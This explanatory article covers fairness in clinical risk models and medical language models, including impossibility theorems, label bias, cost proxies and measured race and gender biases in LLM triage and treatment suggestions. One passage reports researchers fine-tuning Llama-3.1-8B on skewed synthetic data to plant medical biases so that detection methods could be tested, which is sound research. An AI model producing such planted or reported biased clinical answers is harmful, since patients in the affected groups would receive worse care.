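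A related theorem covers risk scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, sick patients get the same average score in both groups, and so do healthy patients. Their proof is short enough to run on the example. Let $x$ be the average score of healthy patients and $y$ that of sick patients. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of sick patients in it, so

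$$800x + 200y = 200 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 900x + 100y = 100$$

These simplify to $4x + y = 1$ and $9x + y = 1$, which are both true only if $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. Every healthy patient would have to get a score of 0% and every sick patient 100%.

All three conditions can hold if prediction is perfect or if the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. For example, a model could give everyone the base rate as their score, which would meet all three conditions but wouldn't help distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Yes/no recommendations allow another exception. A model that never raised a false alarm could have equal TPR, FPR and PPV across groups even if it missed some sick patients, though a "no" would still be wrong more often in the group with more disease.

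Requiring the model to recommend the test to the same share of each group would force even a perfect model to make mistakes. The model in the example recommends the test to 25% of group A and 12.5% of group B, but a perfect model would also recommend it at different rates, 20% and 10%.

### How close to equal a model can get

The theorems are about exact equality, which few hospitals would insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed a margin of five percentage points. They found that true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value could usually all be nearly equal when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20. Of the 32 combinations of a prediction task and a patient or personal characteristic they examined in five real datasets, only three had no solution.

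The worked example also has a solution if the model becomes stricter with group A and recommends the test to 224 patients (140 sick and 84 healthy) instead of 250. The group's true positive rate is then 70%, its false positive rate 10.5% and its positive predictive value 62.5%, all within five points of group B's. But the model now misses ten more sick patients in group A, and a healthy patient there is still almost twice as likely as one in group B to have an unnecessary test, because a five-point difference is large relative to a rate of 6%.

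Medicine is also one of the harder cases, because Bell and colleagues found more solutions when base rates were near 50%, and most diseases are much rarer than that. One of their datasets covered 520 patients at a hospital in Bangladesh, where 90% of the women and 45% of the men had diabetes. In that dataset, the three rates could be nearly equal only if the model selected between 5% and 10% of the patients. The researchers also used the known outcomes to search for solutions, so they showed that a suitable selection of people existed, but not how to train a model to find it.

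Better accuracy helps more reliably. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that a weighted sum of the gaps between two groups equals

$$\text{mean squared error} \times \left[P(A \mid \text{sick}) - P(A \mid \text{healthy})\right]$$

where $P(A \mid \text{sick})$ is group A's share of all the sick patients. For a yes/no model, the error comes from reading each answer as a risk. In the example a "yes" means 60% and a "no" 4.6%, which gives an error of 0.081. Group A has 67% of the sick patients and 47% of the healthy ones, so the total is about 0.016. The gap in false positive rates accounts for roughly half of it. The other half comes from a gap that the table doesn't show: among patients who get a "no", 6.7% in group A have the condition, against 2.9% in group B.

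An adjustment that leaves the error unchanged can only shift this total from one gap to another, and one that makes the model less accurate increases the total. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small total doesn't guarantee small gaps. Still, this link between error and the gaps is a good reason to doubt that fairness requires giving up accuracy. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) reports that both improved in a language model that predicts deaths in intensive care. With a new prompt and no retraining, the probability that the model assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived rose from 0.806 to 0.873. Differences between men and women, and some of those between Black and white patients, shrank by more than 90%.

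### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Some philosophers doubt that there is a dilemma, because fairness may not require satisfying most of the conflicting measures. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines giving people coins at random, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigning each person to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. No predictor could do better, and this one ignores which room a person is in.

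In room A, twelve people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten people have 60% coins and ten have 40% coins. Each coin is labeled with its chance of heads, and a predictor predicts heads when that chance is above 50%. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The false positive rate is still 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rate is 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive value is 75% and 60%. Of the eleven fairness criteria that Hedden examines, only calibration within groups is satisfied. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to fair, which makes them harder to predict.

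Patients can differ in the same way. If a disease causes clear symptoms in one group and vague ones in another, even the best possible reading of the notes will produce more errors in the second group. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a coin's label is a fact about that coin, whereas a patient's risk is an estimate from other people's data. They argue that judging people by others' records needs a moral justification that judging coins doesn't, and that equal error rates may be part of it. Lazar and Stone, other critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others.

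Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. He accepts that they can be evidence of it, and that calibration alone is probably not enough for fairness. Calibration isn't enough for a doctor either. If 20% of group A and 10% of group B had a disease, a model that gave every patient their group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a doctor tell which patients in a group were more likely to be sick. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason for an evaluator to investigate. Vague symptoms may explain the gap, but a hospital can often compensate for them, for instance by ordering another test before it relies on the model.

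### Language models that answer yes or no

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the theorem about scores also covers a language model that writes "I recommend a CT scan" without giving a risk score. A yes/no answer sorts patients into two bins, and the share of sick patients in each bin serves as its score. Calibration then means that a "yes" is right equally often in both groups, and so is a "no". Chouldechova's formula applies directly to these yes/no answers.

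The evaluator first has to turn the text into a yes or a no. "Consider a scan if the pain continues" could count as either, and the choice changes every rate in the table. The five levels of the Emergency Severity Index also have to be split into two groups, for example between levels 2 and 3. With a risk score, a hospital can trade missed diagnoses against false alarms by moving the threshold, but a model that outputs only yes or no has no threshold, so the hospital would have to change the prompt or the model and measure the rates again.

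A well-calibrated model can also answer the same case differently depending on the patient's gender. In the gender-swap triage test by Young and Matthews, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. Yet its calibration, measured against later hospital admission, differed between men and women by only 0.013, so an evaluator who checked only calibration would have missed the problem. The impossibility theorems don't explain the difference in triage levels, because no difference in base rates can justify different answers to the same case.

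### Choosing the error that matters most

*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* advises developers to choose the measure that suits the clinical task, but says there are no general criteria for doing so. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing tool for clinical risk models, calculates all the common measures and leaves the hospital to decide which gaps are unacceptable. The best way to choose a measure is to consider what happens to patients when the model is wrong. The hospital should choose before it sees the results, or it may pick whichever measure makes the model look best.

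If the main danger is a missed diagnosis, such as a heart attack, and the follow-up is a blood test, equal true positive rates should take priority. Unequal false positive rates are then tolerable, because the extra patients flagged in group A only have an unnecessary blood test.

Positive predictive value matters more when a positive result leads to an invasive procedure, because a false alarm can then injure a healthy person. Patients deciding whether to accept the risk of a biopsy need to know how likely they are to have the disease. If the recommendation is right 60% of the time in one group and 40% in another, patients in the second group have less reason to consent. The hospital should still count the false positives in each group, since they show how many healthy people are recommended a procedure they don't need.

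A scarce bed is a different case because giving it to one patient denies it to another. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call such decisions "polar", meaning that nearly everyone would prefer the same answer, and argue that fairness criteria properly apply to them. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) argues that when resources are limited, ranking patients correctly matters more than calibration. The calibrated but useless model above would put every patient in group A ahead of all 100 sick patients in group B. So the evaluator should check how often the model ranks a patient who needs the bed above one who doesn't, especially when they belong to different groups. A yes or no from the model isn't enough for this, because 375 patients in the worked example would tie for first place.

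## How uneven clinical data reaches a model's suggestions

A language model learns about patients from what other people have written about them, and problems can arise at several points between a patient falling ill and the model suggesting a treatment. Some people never appear in the text, and clinicians describe others wrongly. Training favours whatever is common in the text. Developers and hospitals then change the model's behaviour with more training and prompts.

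Researchers have tested some of these steps by changing one thing and checking whether the model's answers change. They have only inferred others, usually because a pattern in the text resembles a pattern in the answers. The step from pretraining text to a biased suggestion is mostly inferred, because few researchers can afford to train a large model twice on different text. In *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies and sorted the causes of bias into the data and the model, but the two are hard to separate without access to a model's training. For example, Gemini recommends strong opioids more often than GPT-4, and they attribute this to the model, although the two models also learned from different data.

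### Who gets into the records

MIMIC-III, a widely used collection of hospital records, covers over 40,000 patients treated at a single Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) used 17,281 sentences from its notes, annotated with patients' race and ethnicity. The annotations included three Native American patients and no Pacific Islanders, so the study had to exclude both groups. When a group is this rare in the records, a model learns little about it and relies on its inductive bias instead, and researchers can't easily check what the model has learned.

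Most pretraining text comes from outside hospitals. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that models handle clinical jargon better when it appears more often in pretraining text, but that much of the jargon common in clinical notes is rare there. This is a correlation, though a causal link is plausible. Journals also have gaps, because they report on trials that enrolled far fewer women than men. It is reasonable to infer that a model's advice about women is less reliable as a result, but proving this would require training the same model on a more balanced literature.

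### Missed diagnoses

Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups, A and B, have a disease. Doctors detect 90% of the cases in group A and 60% in group B, and never diagnose the disease in a healthy person.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Have a recorded diagnosis | 90 | 60 |
| True base rate | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded base rate | 9% | 6% |

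A model that learns from these records will estimate a lower risk for group B. More records of the same kind would reduce the sampling error but leave group B's 6% four percentage points too low. The typical sampling error of that figure is about 0.75 percentage points with 1,000 patients and about 0.02 with a million.

The records alone can't reveal the problem either. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases that doctors detect, so a recorded rate of 6% could mean a true rate of 10% with 60% detection, or a true rate of 6% with perfect detection. Telling these apart requires outside information, such as a survey that tests everyone in a sample.

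This is label bias. A test that uses the records as the truth would give a perfect score to a model that missed 40% of the cases in group B. A model that found every case would score worse, because the test would count false alarms for 10 of the 910 patients recorded as healthy in group A (1.1%) and 40 of the 940 in group B (4.3%). An evaluator might then conclude that the model overdiagnoses group B.

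Training-data skew is a different problem from missed diagnoses. If group B had only 50 patients in the records but doctors had diagnosed all of them correctly, more records would steadily improve the estimate. The two problems often occur together, because people who rarely see a doctor have both fewer records and more undiagnosed illness. So an evaluator who finds that a model does badly for a small group shouldn't assume that more data will help.

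### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Even correct records can also mislead if developers train a program to predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. It wasn't a language model, but programs like it affected millions of people. The program gave each patient a risk score, which the researchers compared with signs of how ill the patient was, such as poorly controlled disease. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

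The program predicted health care costs rather than illness. The American health care system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so checking its calibration against cost would not have revealed the problem. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

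They then worked with the program's developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. This is good causal evidence, because the improvement came from changing what the program predicted. Adding more Black patients to the data would not have helped, since their costs would have been low too. Later papers sometimes describe the case loosely; *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, for instance, attributes it to "training data biases".

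Language models don't usually predict costs, but developers who fine-tune them also need labels, and the available ones are often stand-ins for medical need, such as the urgency level a nurse assigned or whether the hospital admitted the patient. Either could lead to the same error if access to care or nurses' judgement differs between groups.

### Treatment and description

The treatment a patient receives is another imperfect stand-in for need. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* cites two reviews for the finding that doctors offer Black patients pain medication less often than white patients with comparable pain. False beliefs about Black people's biology may be part of the reason. In a 2016 study by Hoffman and colleagues, medical students and residents who held such beliefs were more likely to underestimate Black patients' pain and recommend inadequate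 treatment. These decisions appear in the chart as ordinary entries with a drug and a dose, so a model that learns to predict treatments from such charts could learn to offer Black patients less pain treatment. False beliefs can also enter the training text directly. Jia and colleagues found that a noticeable share of pretraining documents support disputed medical claims, which models may then repeat.

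Whether models have learned to undertreat the same patients is less clear. The study of sparse autoencoders tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on 100 cases in which the patient should get pain medication. When the case described the patient as Black instead of white, the larger model leaned slightly away from medication and the smaller one slightly towards it. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on different collections of text. Those trained on a large health care collection overprescribed opioids for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients and underprescribed them for elderly people, while models trained on general web text had other patterns. This comparison is closer to an experiment because the researchers chose the training text, but some of the models also differed in design. Unequal pain care is a plausible source of bias in models, but it can't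 be used to predict which way a particular model will lean.

Clinicians also judge patients in the words they choose. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) lists "noncompliant" and "lazy" as stigmatising words and "pleasant" and "engaged" as favourable ones. Whether a word is stigmatising can depend on context. The paper's annotators marked "unwilling" as stigmatising in a note about a woman in labour, but as neutral in a note about a relative who wouldn't discuss a patient's history.

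Such words may be more common in notes about some groups. According to the audit of ClinicalBERT, "refused" appears 15.4 times per 10,000 words in MIMIC-III notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients. These rates are unadjusted, so differences in illness or length of stay could explain part of the gap. The words can reach a model through its training and through the chart a hospital gives it to read. Researchers have tested the chart route by experiment, but the training route remains an inference.

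### Which diseases the text links to which groups

Pretraining text also contains information, both accurate and inaccurate, about who gets which disease. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) tried to trace this information from the text to the model. They used The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text that is open to inspection, and two families of models trained only on it, Pythia and Mamba. For 89 diseases, they counted how often the disease's name appeared near words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender categories. They then measured the probability the models assigned to sentences such as "arthritis patients are usually Hispanic in America". For each disease, they ranked the groups once using the text and once using the model. For 15 of the diseases, they also had a ranking from official American statistics.

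White people ranked first in the text for 87 of the 89 diseases, and Indigenous people and Pacific Islanders consistently ranked last. Indigenous people often had the highest rates in the official statistics. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tau was close to zero between the Pythia and Mamba rankings and the real ones. A wider set of models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, did no better, with a median of −0.05 and a maximum of 0.33.

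Part of the mismatch between the text and the statistics comes from the method. The text ranking uses raw counts, while the official figures are rates per 10,000 people. White people are the largest group in the United States, so even accurate text might mention them most often. The counts also include irrelevant phrases such as "white blood cells".

The link between the text and the models was weaker than the introduction to *Cross-Care* implies. The models' rankings were usually closer to the text's rankings than to the real rates, especially for gender. For race, however, the top-ranked group often differed between the models and the text. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while in the text Indigenous people were second from last for 86 of the 89. *Cross-Care* is good evidence that these models misrepresented who gets which disease, but weaker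 evidence that the words appearing together in the text were the cause.

Other work from the period has similar limits. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compared links between diseases and groups in web text with GPT-4's answers, but nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what text GPT-4 was trained on. ClinicalBERT sometimes contradicted its training notes. For example, it gave the word "refused" a lower probability for Black women than for white men, although the word is more common in notes about Black patients. The audit is small and reports 17 significant results in one place and 32 in another, so its exact percentages deserve little weight.

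Models can also exaggerate real differences. Ahsan and colleagues asked OLMo-7B, an open model, to invent patients with particular diseases, and compared the invented patients with published figures for American patients.

| Disease and group | Share of OLMo's invented patients | Share of real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis, women | 94% | 76% |
| Sarcoidosis, women | 98% | 64% |
| Sarcoidosis, Black people | 69% | 38% |
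| Hepatitis B, Asian people | 74% | 21% |

The way models produce text may explain part of this. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours likelier words, and at settings below 1 it favours them more than its own probabilities would. If a model has learned a probability $p$ for one of two words, it writes that word with probability

$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

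where $T$ is the temperature. At a common setting of 0.7, a model that had correctly learned that 76% of people with multiple sclerosis are women would make 84% of its invented patients women. That is still well short of 94%, so the temperature can't be the whole explanation. These are invented patients and not treatment decisions, but a model that so strongly associates a disease with women might be slower to suggest it for a man.

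### What training on average error does

Suppose that 900 patients need 10 units of a drug and 100 patients need 14, and that a program has to learn a single dose for all of them. If its training minimises the average squared error, it will settle on the mean:

$$\frac{900 \times 10 + 100 \times 14}{1000} = 10.4$$

The dose is wrong by 0.4 units for the larger group and 3.6 units for the smaller one, because the larger group has nine times as much influence on the average. This happens even though the records are all correct and the training has worked as intended.

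Balancing the sample so that both groups count equally shifts error from the smaller group to the larger, because no single dose suits both. After balancing, the program suggests 12 units, which is two too many for the larger group and two too few for the smaller. The smaller group's error falls, but the larger group's rises from 0.4 units to 2, and the total error across all 1,000 patients rises from 720 units to 2,000.

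If the program can take group membership into account, it can learn 10 units for one group and 14 for the other, and the error disappears. What remains is a difference in certainty. Real patients vary around their group's average, and if they vary equally in both groups, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard errors of the two estimates are

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{900}} = \frac{\sigma}{30} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{100}} = \frac{\sigma}{10}$$

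The smaller group's estimate has three times the standard error. With a standard deviation of 3 units, the standard error would be 0.1 units for the larger group and 0.3 units for the smaller one. Adding records from 800 more patients to the smaller group would make the two standard errors equal.

Those extra records help only if the doses in them are right. Suppose doctors had been giving the smaller group 12 units when it needed 14. A program trained on those doses would learn to suggest 12 for that group, and 800 more records like them would only reinforce the error. Balancing the sample wouldn't help either, because it only changes how much each record counts.

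A language model predicts words rather than averages, which can make the error larger for the smaller group. Suppose that 90% of otherwise identical notes continue with "10 units" and 10% with "14 units". Pretraining pushes the model towards assigning these continuations probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the model always writes the most likely one, it will recommend 10 units for everyone, and the smaller group's dose will be too low by the full 4 units. The model can do better only if something in the note indicates who needs more, ideally the clinical reason, such as the patient's weight.

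All this follows from the arithmetic, so it doesn't need an experiment. But real notes contain far more detail than this example, and a wrong dose from a real model could have many other causes.

### What models store about patient groups

A model can respond to a patient's group even when the text doesn't state it. Only 4.3% of the hospital discharge summaries in the study of sparse autoencoders mentioned race, yet a single internal feature of the larger Gemma model distinguished Black from white patients fairly well. The feature would rank a Black patient above a white patient 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

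Hu and colleagues tested such indirect cues by asking three open models to guess patients' race from sentences in hospital notes that mentioned a language or a country but not race. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian, perhaps because Russian was the language mentioned most often for white patients in these notes. When the researchers reversed the activity of internal units associated with explicit racial terms, about 80% of Llama's most common errors became correct answers. These units therefore causally affect the model's guess about race, but the researchers didn't test whether they also affect a diagnosis or a treatment.

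Ahsan and colleagues tested how a patient's gender affects a clinical judgement, the risk of depression, using 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety from which they had removed the gendered words. While OLMo-7B read each summary, they inserted the internal activity that the model had produced for "The patient is Male" or "The patient is Female". The model rated patients as at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often with the female version. A similar experiment with race found a difference of about 8 points between Black and white patients, though the size of the difference varied a lot with the wording of the question. The summaries were identical in each comparison, so the model's internal representation of the patient's group caused the difference. It is still uncertain where the model learned this association. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so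 the model may have learned a real difference in illness, a difference in who gets a diagnosis, or both.

In the study of sparse autoencoders, the feature for Black patients also responded to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration in hospital notes. The researchers artificially strengthened this feature while the two Gemma models processed summaries of 500 patients' hospital stays. This raised the share of patients rated at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening the equivalent features for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason, so a doctor reading them would not have noticed its influence.

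This shows that the association can change an answer, but strengthening a feature may push a model into a state that no ordinary note would produce. Removing the feature is a better test of its normal role. When the smaller model generated fictional patients who abused cocaine, removing the feature cut the share who were Black from 88% to 46%. In more realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient's risk from real hospital notes, the researchers removed every race-related feature they had identified, and the models' preference for yes or no changed by less than 3%. Either these features matter little in realistic tasks, or the models also store the same information elsewhere.

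### What later training and the prompt change

In *Cross-Care*, Chen and colleagues found that later training made little difference to how Llama 2 ranked racial groups by disease. They compared versions with the same pretraining, which isolates the effect of later training, at least for these older models. Some versions ranked the groups almost exactly as the original had. The version trained with human feedback and one trained on more medical text changed more, but neither came closer to the real disease rates.

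Later training can also introduce bias. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) built biased models to test methods of detecting bias. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions with skewed answers, so that it would favour rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. Each bias took only 2,000 synthetic examples, 1,500 with the relevant patient group and 500 without. One of the models biased by age chose the biased answer in about 72% of test questions about young patients. It conversed almost as well as before but became noticeably less accurate on general medical questions.

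This experiment is clear causal evidence that skewed fine-tuning data can bias a model's medical answers. But its training examples always paired the patient's group with the biased answer. A hospital's records would be much less one-sided, and the experiment doesn't show how much skew is enough to bias a model.

The effect of the prompt is the easiest to test because researchers can change the prompt without retraining the model. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then changed up to 21 words, phrases or sentences to express doubt, blame or contempt, but kept the vital signs and test results the same. For example, they changed "still has 10/10 pain" to say that the patient was "insisting" on it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, chose between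 four levels of treatment.

All nine models shifted towards less intensive treatment, and a single stigmatising sentence was enough to affect their choices. The effect grew with the number of changes and was much larger than that of changing the patient's name, age, gender or race. Making the models reason for longer reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Having them first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well.

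The size of the harm is harder to judge. The scoring counts more treatment as better, but the largest opioid dose isn't right for every patient. Some of the stigmatising phrases also leave out information. One neutral note records that a patient has 8 to 10 pain crises a year, while the stigmatising version records only that he is in the emergency department "frequently". The missing information could change a treatment decision even if the note weren't insulting.

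If clinicians use this language more often about one group, a model could treat that group worse without any information about who belongs to it. A test that changes only the patient's stated race would miss this effect. The counts of "refused" in the Boston notes suggest that the effect could occur, but the evidence about the notes and the models comes from separate studies, so the link between them is still an inference.

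Even a well-meant instruction can change a model's answers. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) added one sentence about diversity, equity and inclusion to medical questions that gave no demographic details. All 47 models sometimes invented details, such as the patient's race or poor access to care. Most were harmless, but some changed the recommended answer.

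Models now also write some of the records that later models may learn from. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians finalised. Stigmatising terms appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions, and clinicians introduced such terms more often than they removed them. The researchers counted words from a list, and some of these, like "unwilling", are stigmatising only in some contexts, so the true figures may be lower. Still, a hospital can't assume that a clinician's review will remove this language before the note enters the record.

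## Deciding which differences between patient groups are justified

A test can show that a model treats two groups of patients differently, but not whether it should. If a model suggests a heart scan to men more often than to women, the result looks the same whether the men were at higher risk or the model undervalued the women's symptoms. An evaluator therefore has to decide before testing which differences are justified, because afterwards it is easy to think of a medical reason for whatever the model did.

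### What need and preference leave unexplained

Health researchers have long had to decide which differences in how doctors treat patients are justified. *Unequal Treatment* (2003), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defines a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that remains after accounting for access to care, clinical need, patients' preferences and the appropriateness of the treatment. It attributes disparities to the way health systems and regulations work and to discrimination, a term it uses broadly to include uncertainty as well as prejudice and stereotypes. A doctor who has trouble understanding a patient's symptoms relies more on expectations about similar patients, so the treatment may fit this patient less well.

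The committee excluded differences due to access because Congress had asked about those that access couldn't explain. Someone evaluating a language model shouldn't exclude them. Poor insurance may explain why a patient received weaker treatment in the past, but it isn't a clinical reason for a model to suggest weaker treatment now.

Patient preferences can justify a difference, but the committee counted only choices based on a full and accurate understanding of the options. *Population Health Could Do Far More to Mitigate Health Disparities* gives the example of implanted defibrillators, which Black patients receive less often than white patients with comparable medical reasons for one. If Black patients hear about the device and decline surgery more often, equalizing the rates would override their wishes. If doctors tell them about it less often, the gap is a disparity. A model trained on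 implant records can't distinguish these explanations. Even if the preference is real, the next patient may not share it, so a model should still offer the device and let that patient choose.

### Allowed and disallowed paths

A characteristic such as sex or race can affect a decision through several causal paths. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect through a path that should not be allowed. For example, it is acceptable for an applicant's gender to affect a hiring decision through qualifications the job requires, but not directly. Which paths to allow depends on the field. A fitness test may be a fair way to choose builders but not accountants, even though gender affects applicants' chances through the test in the same way for both jobs.

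A patient's sex may justifiably change a model's suggestion if it affects their risk of disease. The suggestion shouldn't change because the patient's sex led a clinician to describe them dismissively, or because the word "female" appears when sex is medically irrelevant.

Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, calls the factors that may properly influence a decision "allowable". For decisions about strengthening a patient's blood pressure treatment, he counts age, sex, current blood pressure and diabetes as allowable, but not education or insurance. An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose diabetes is the only relevant medical difference between two groups, and patients with diabetes need stronger treatment more often.

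| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with diabetes | 30% | 50% |
| Model suggests stronger treatment, with diabetes | 80% | 70% |
| Model suggests stronger treatment, without diabetes | 40% | 30% |
| Model suggests stronger treatment, overall | 52% | 50% |

The overall rates are almost equal, but group B has more diabetes and so should get stronger treatment more often. If the model treated group B's patients as it treats group A's, it would suggest stronger treatment to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% of them. Let $Y(g, m)$ be the model's suggestion for a patient whom it takes to be in group $g$ and who has medical condition $m$, and let $M_A$ and $M_B$ be the conditions that patients in each group actually have. The gap then splits into two parts:

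$$\underbrace{E[Y(B, M_B)] - E[Y(A, M_B)]}_{50\% - 60\% \,=\, -10} \; + \; \underbrace{E[Y(A, M_B)] - E[Y(A, M_A)]}_{60\% - 52\% \,=\, +8}$$

The direct path lowers group B's rate by ten percentage points, but the allowed path through diabetes raises it by eight. An evaluator who compared only the overall rates would see a two-point gap and miss the ten-point disadvantage.

The result depends on which factors count as allowable, and Jackson points out that this can change with the purpose of the comparison. Diabetes is allowable when judging a treatment decision, because the right treatment depends on it. It may not be allowable when comparing patients' outcomes after treatment, because unequal access to care helped cause the diabetes, and adjusting for it would hide that effect. He treats these choices as judgements about fairness that can't be made from data alone.

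A stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, forbids race or sex from affecting the decision, even indirectly. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved that this standard and several related ones almost always lead to policies that everyone would consider worse than an available alternative. In their main example, a college that wants more graduates and a more diverse student body will usually get less of both than it could have had if it follows any of the common causal definitions. One prominent definition would require it to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. In triage, counterfactual fairness could mean ignoring a patient's blood pressure, because race can affect blood pressure through living conditions.

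The proof also covers rules that block only some of the paths, so it is a good argument against making a model obey any such rule exactly. An evaluator can still use the paths to find out where a gap comes from.

### Whether models recognise differences that matter

Deciding which paths to allow involves both facts and values. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* by sorting the questions used to test language models into three types. Descriptive questions have a factual answer, such as whether gout is more common in men. Normative questions depend on a value, such as whether two equally sick patients with different insurance should wait equally long. Correlation-based questions test for associations without specifying whether the answer should match the world as it is or as it should be. One example is a request to invent a patient with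 sarcoidosis. If a model makes nearly all such patients women, a teacher who wants realistic cases has reason to object, but one who wants to illustrate a typical patient may not.

The researchers reviewed 37 existing fairness tests and found that 32 were based on treating groups identically. They therefore built a test of difference awareness, a model's ability to treat groups differently where the facts or norms call for it. The test has eight sets of 2,000 questions each. In each set, half of the questions require the model to distinguish between two groups and half to treat them alike. In one legal question, a shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap but has to accommodate a hijab.

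If a model picks the right group in $c$ of the 1,000 questions where groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in $w$ of the 1,000 where they don't, its two scores are

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{c}{1000} \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{c}{c + w}$$

A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero for difference awareness. A model that always picks a group and gets 900 of the first thousand right scores 0.9 for difference awareness but only 0.47 (900/1,900) for contextual awareness.

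The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on popular fairness tests, with scores of at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, and instructions to be unbiased usually made difference awareness worse. None of the questions were medical, so the results are a reason to check whether medical models miss justified differences, but they don't show how often that happens.

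In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues replied in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models have this awareness but don't use it. They think a model that faces a hard question about fairness instead applies the easier rule of treating everyone the same. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether a situation called for equal or different treatment before answering the question. This two-step method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. In six of the seven models the researchers looked inside, the units linked to equal treatment were more active than those linked to different treatment in over 70% of cases when the model answered normally.

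This is some evidence for their explanation, but the improvement may have a simpler cause. Half of the situations called for equal treatment, yet in the first step the seven smaller models chose "different" for most situations in every question set, and Llama-3-8B chose it for at least 98.9% of them. The difference awareness score counts only questions where the groups do differ, so a model can raise it by answering "different" regardless of the question. In two of the four question sets, giving the models the wrong answer to the first step hardly changed their final answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut may have moved to the first step instead of disappearing. They also used only normative questions, so their results provide little evidence about how models handle medical facts. An evaluator can still separate the steps by checking whether a model can identify a difference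 between groups and then whether it applies that difference to a patient.

### Questions to ask of each difference

An evaluator can ask the same five questions about any difference between groups:

1. Does the patient's identity change the risk, given everything else in the record?
2. Did unequal care produce the evidence for the difference?
3. Is a more direct variable available?
4. Who gains and who loses?
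5. Is the difference the right size?

Suppose that 2% of patients in group A and 8% in group B have a disease. A patient from each group has the same symptom, which is five times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. Doctors call this ratio the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update the risk:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

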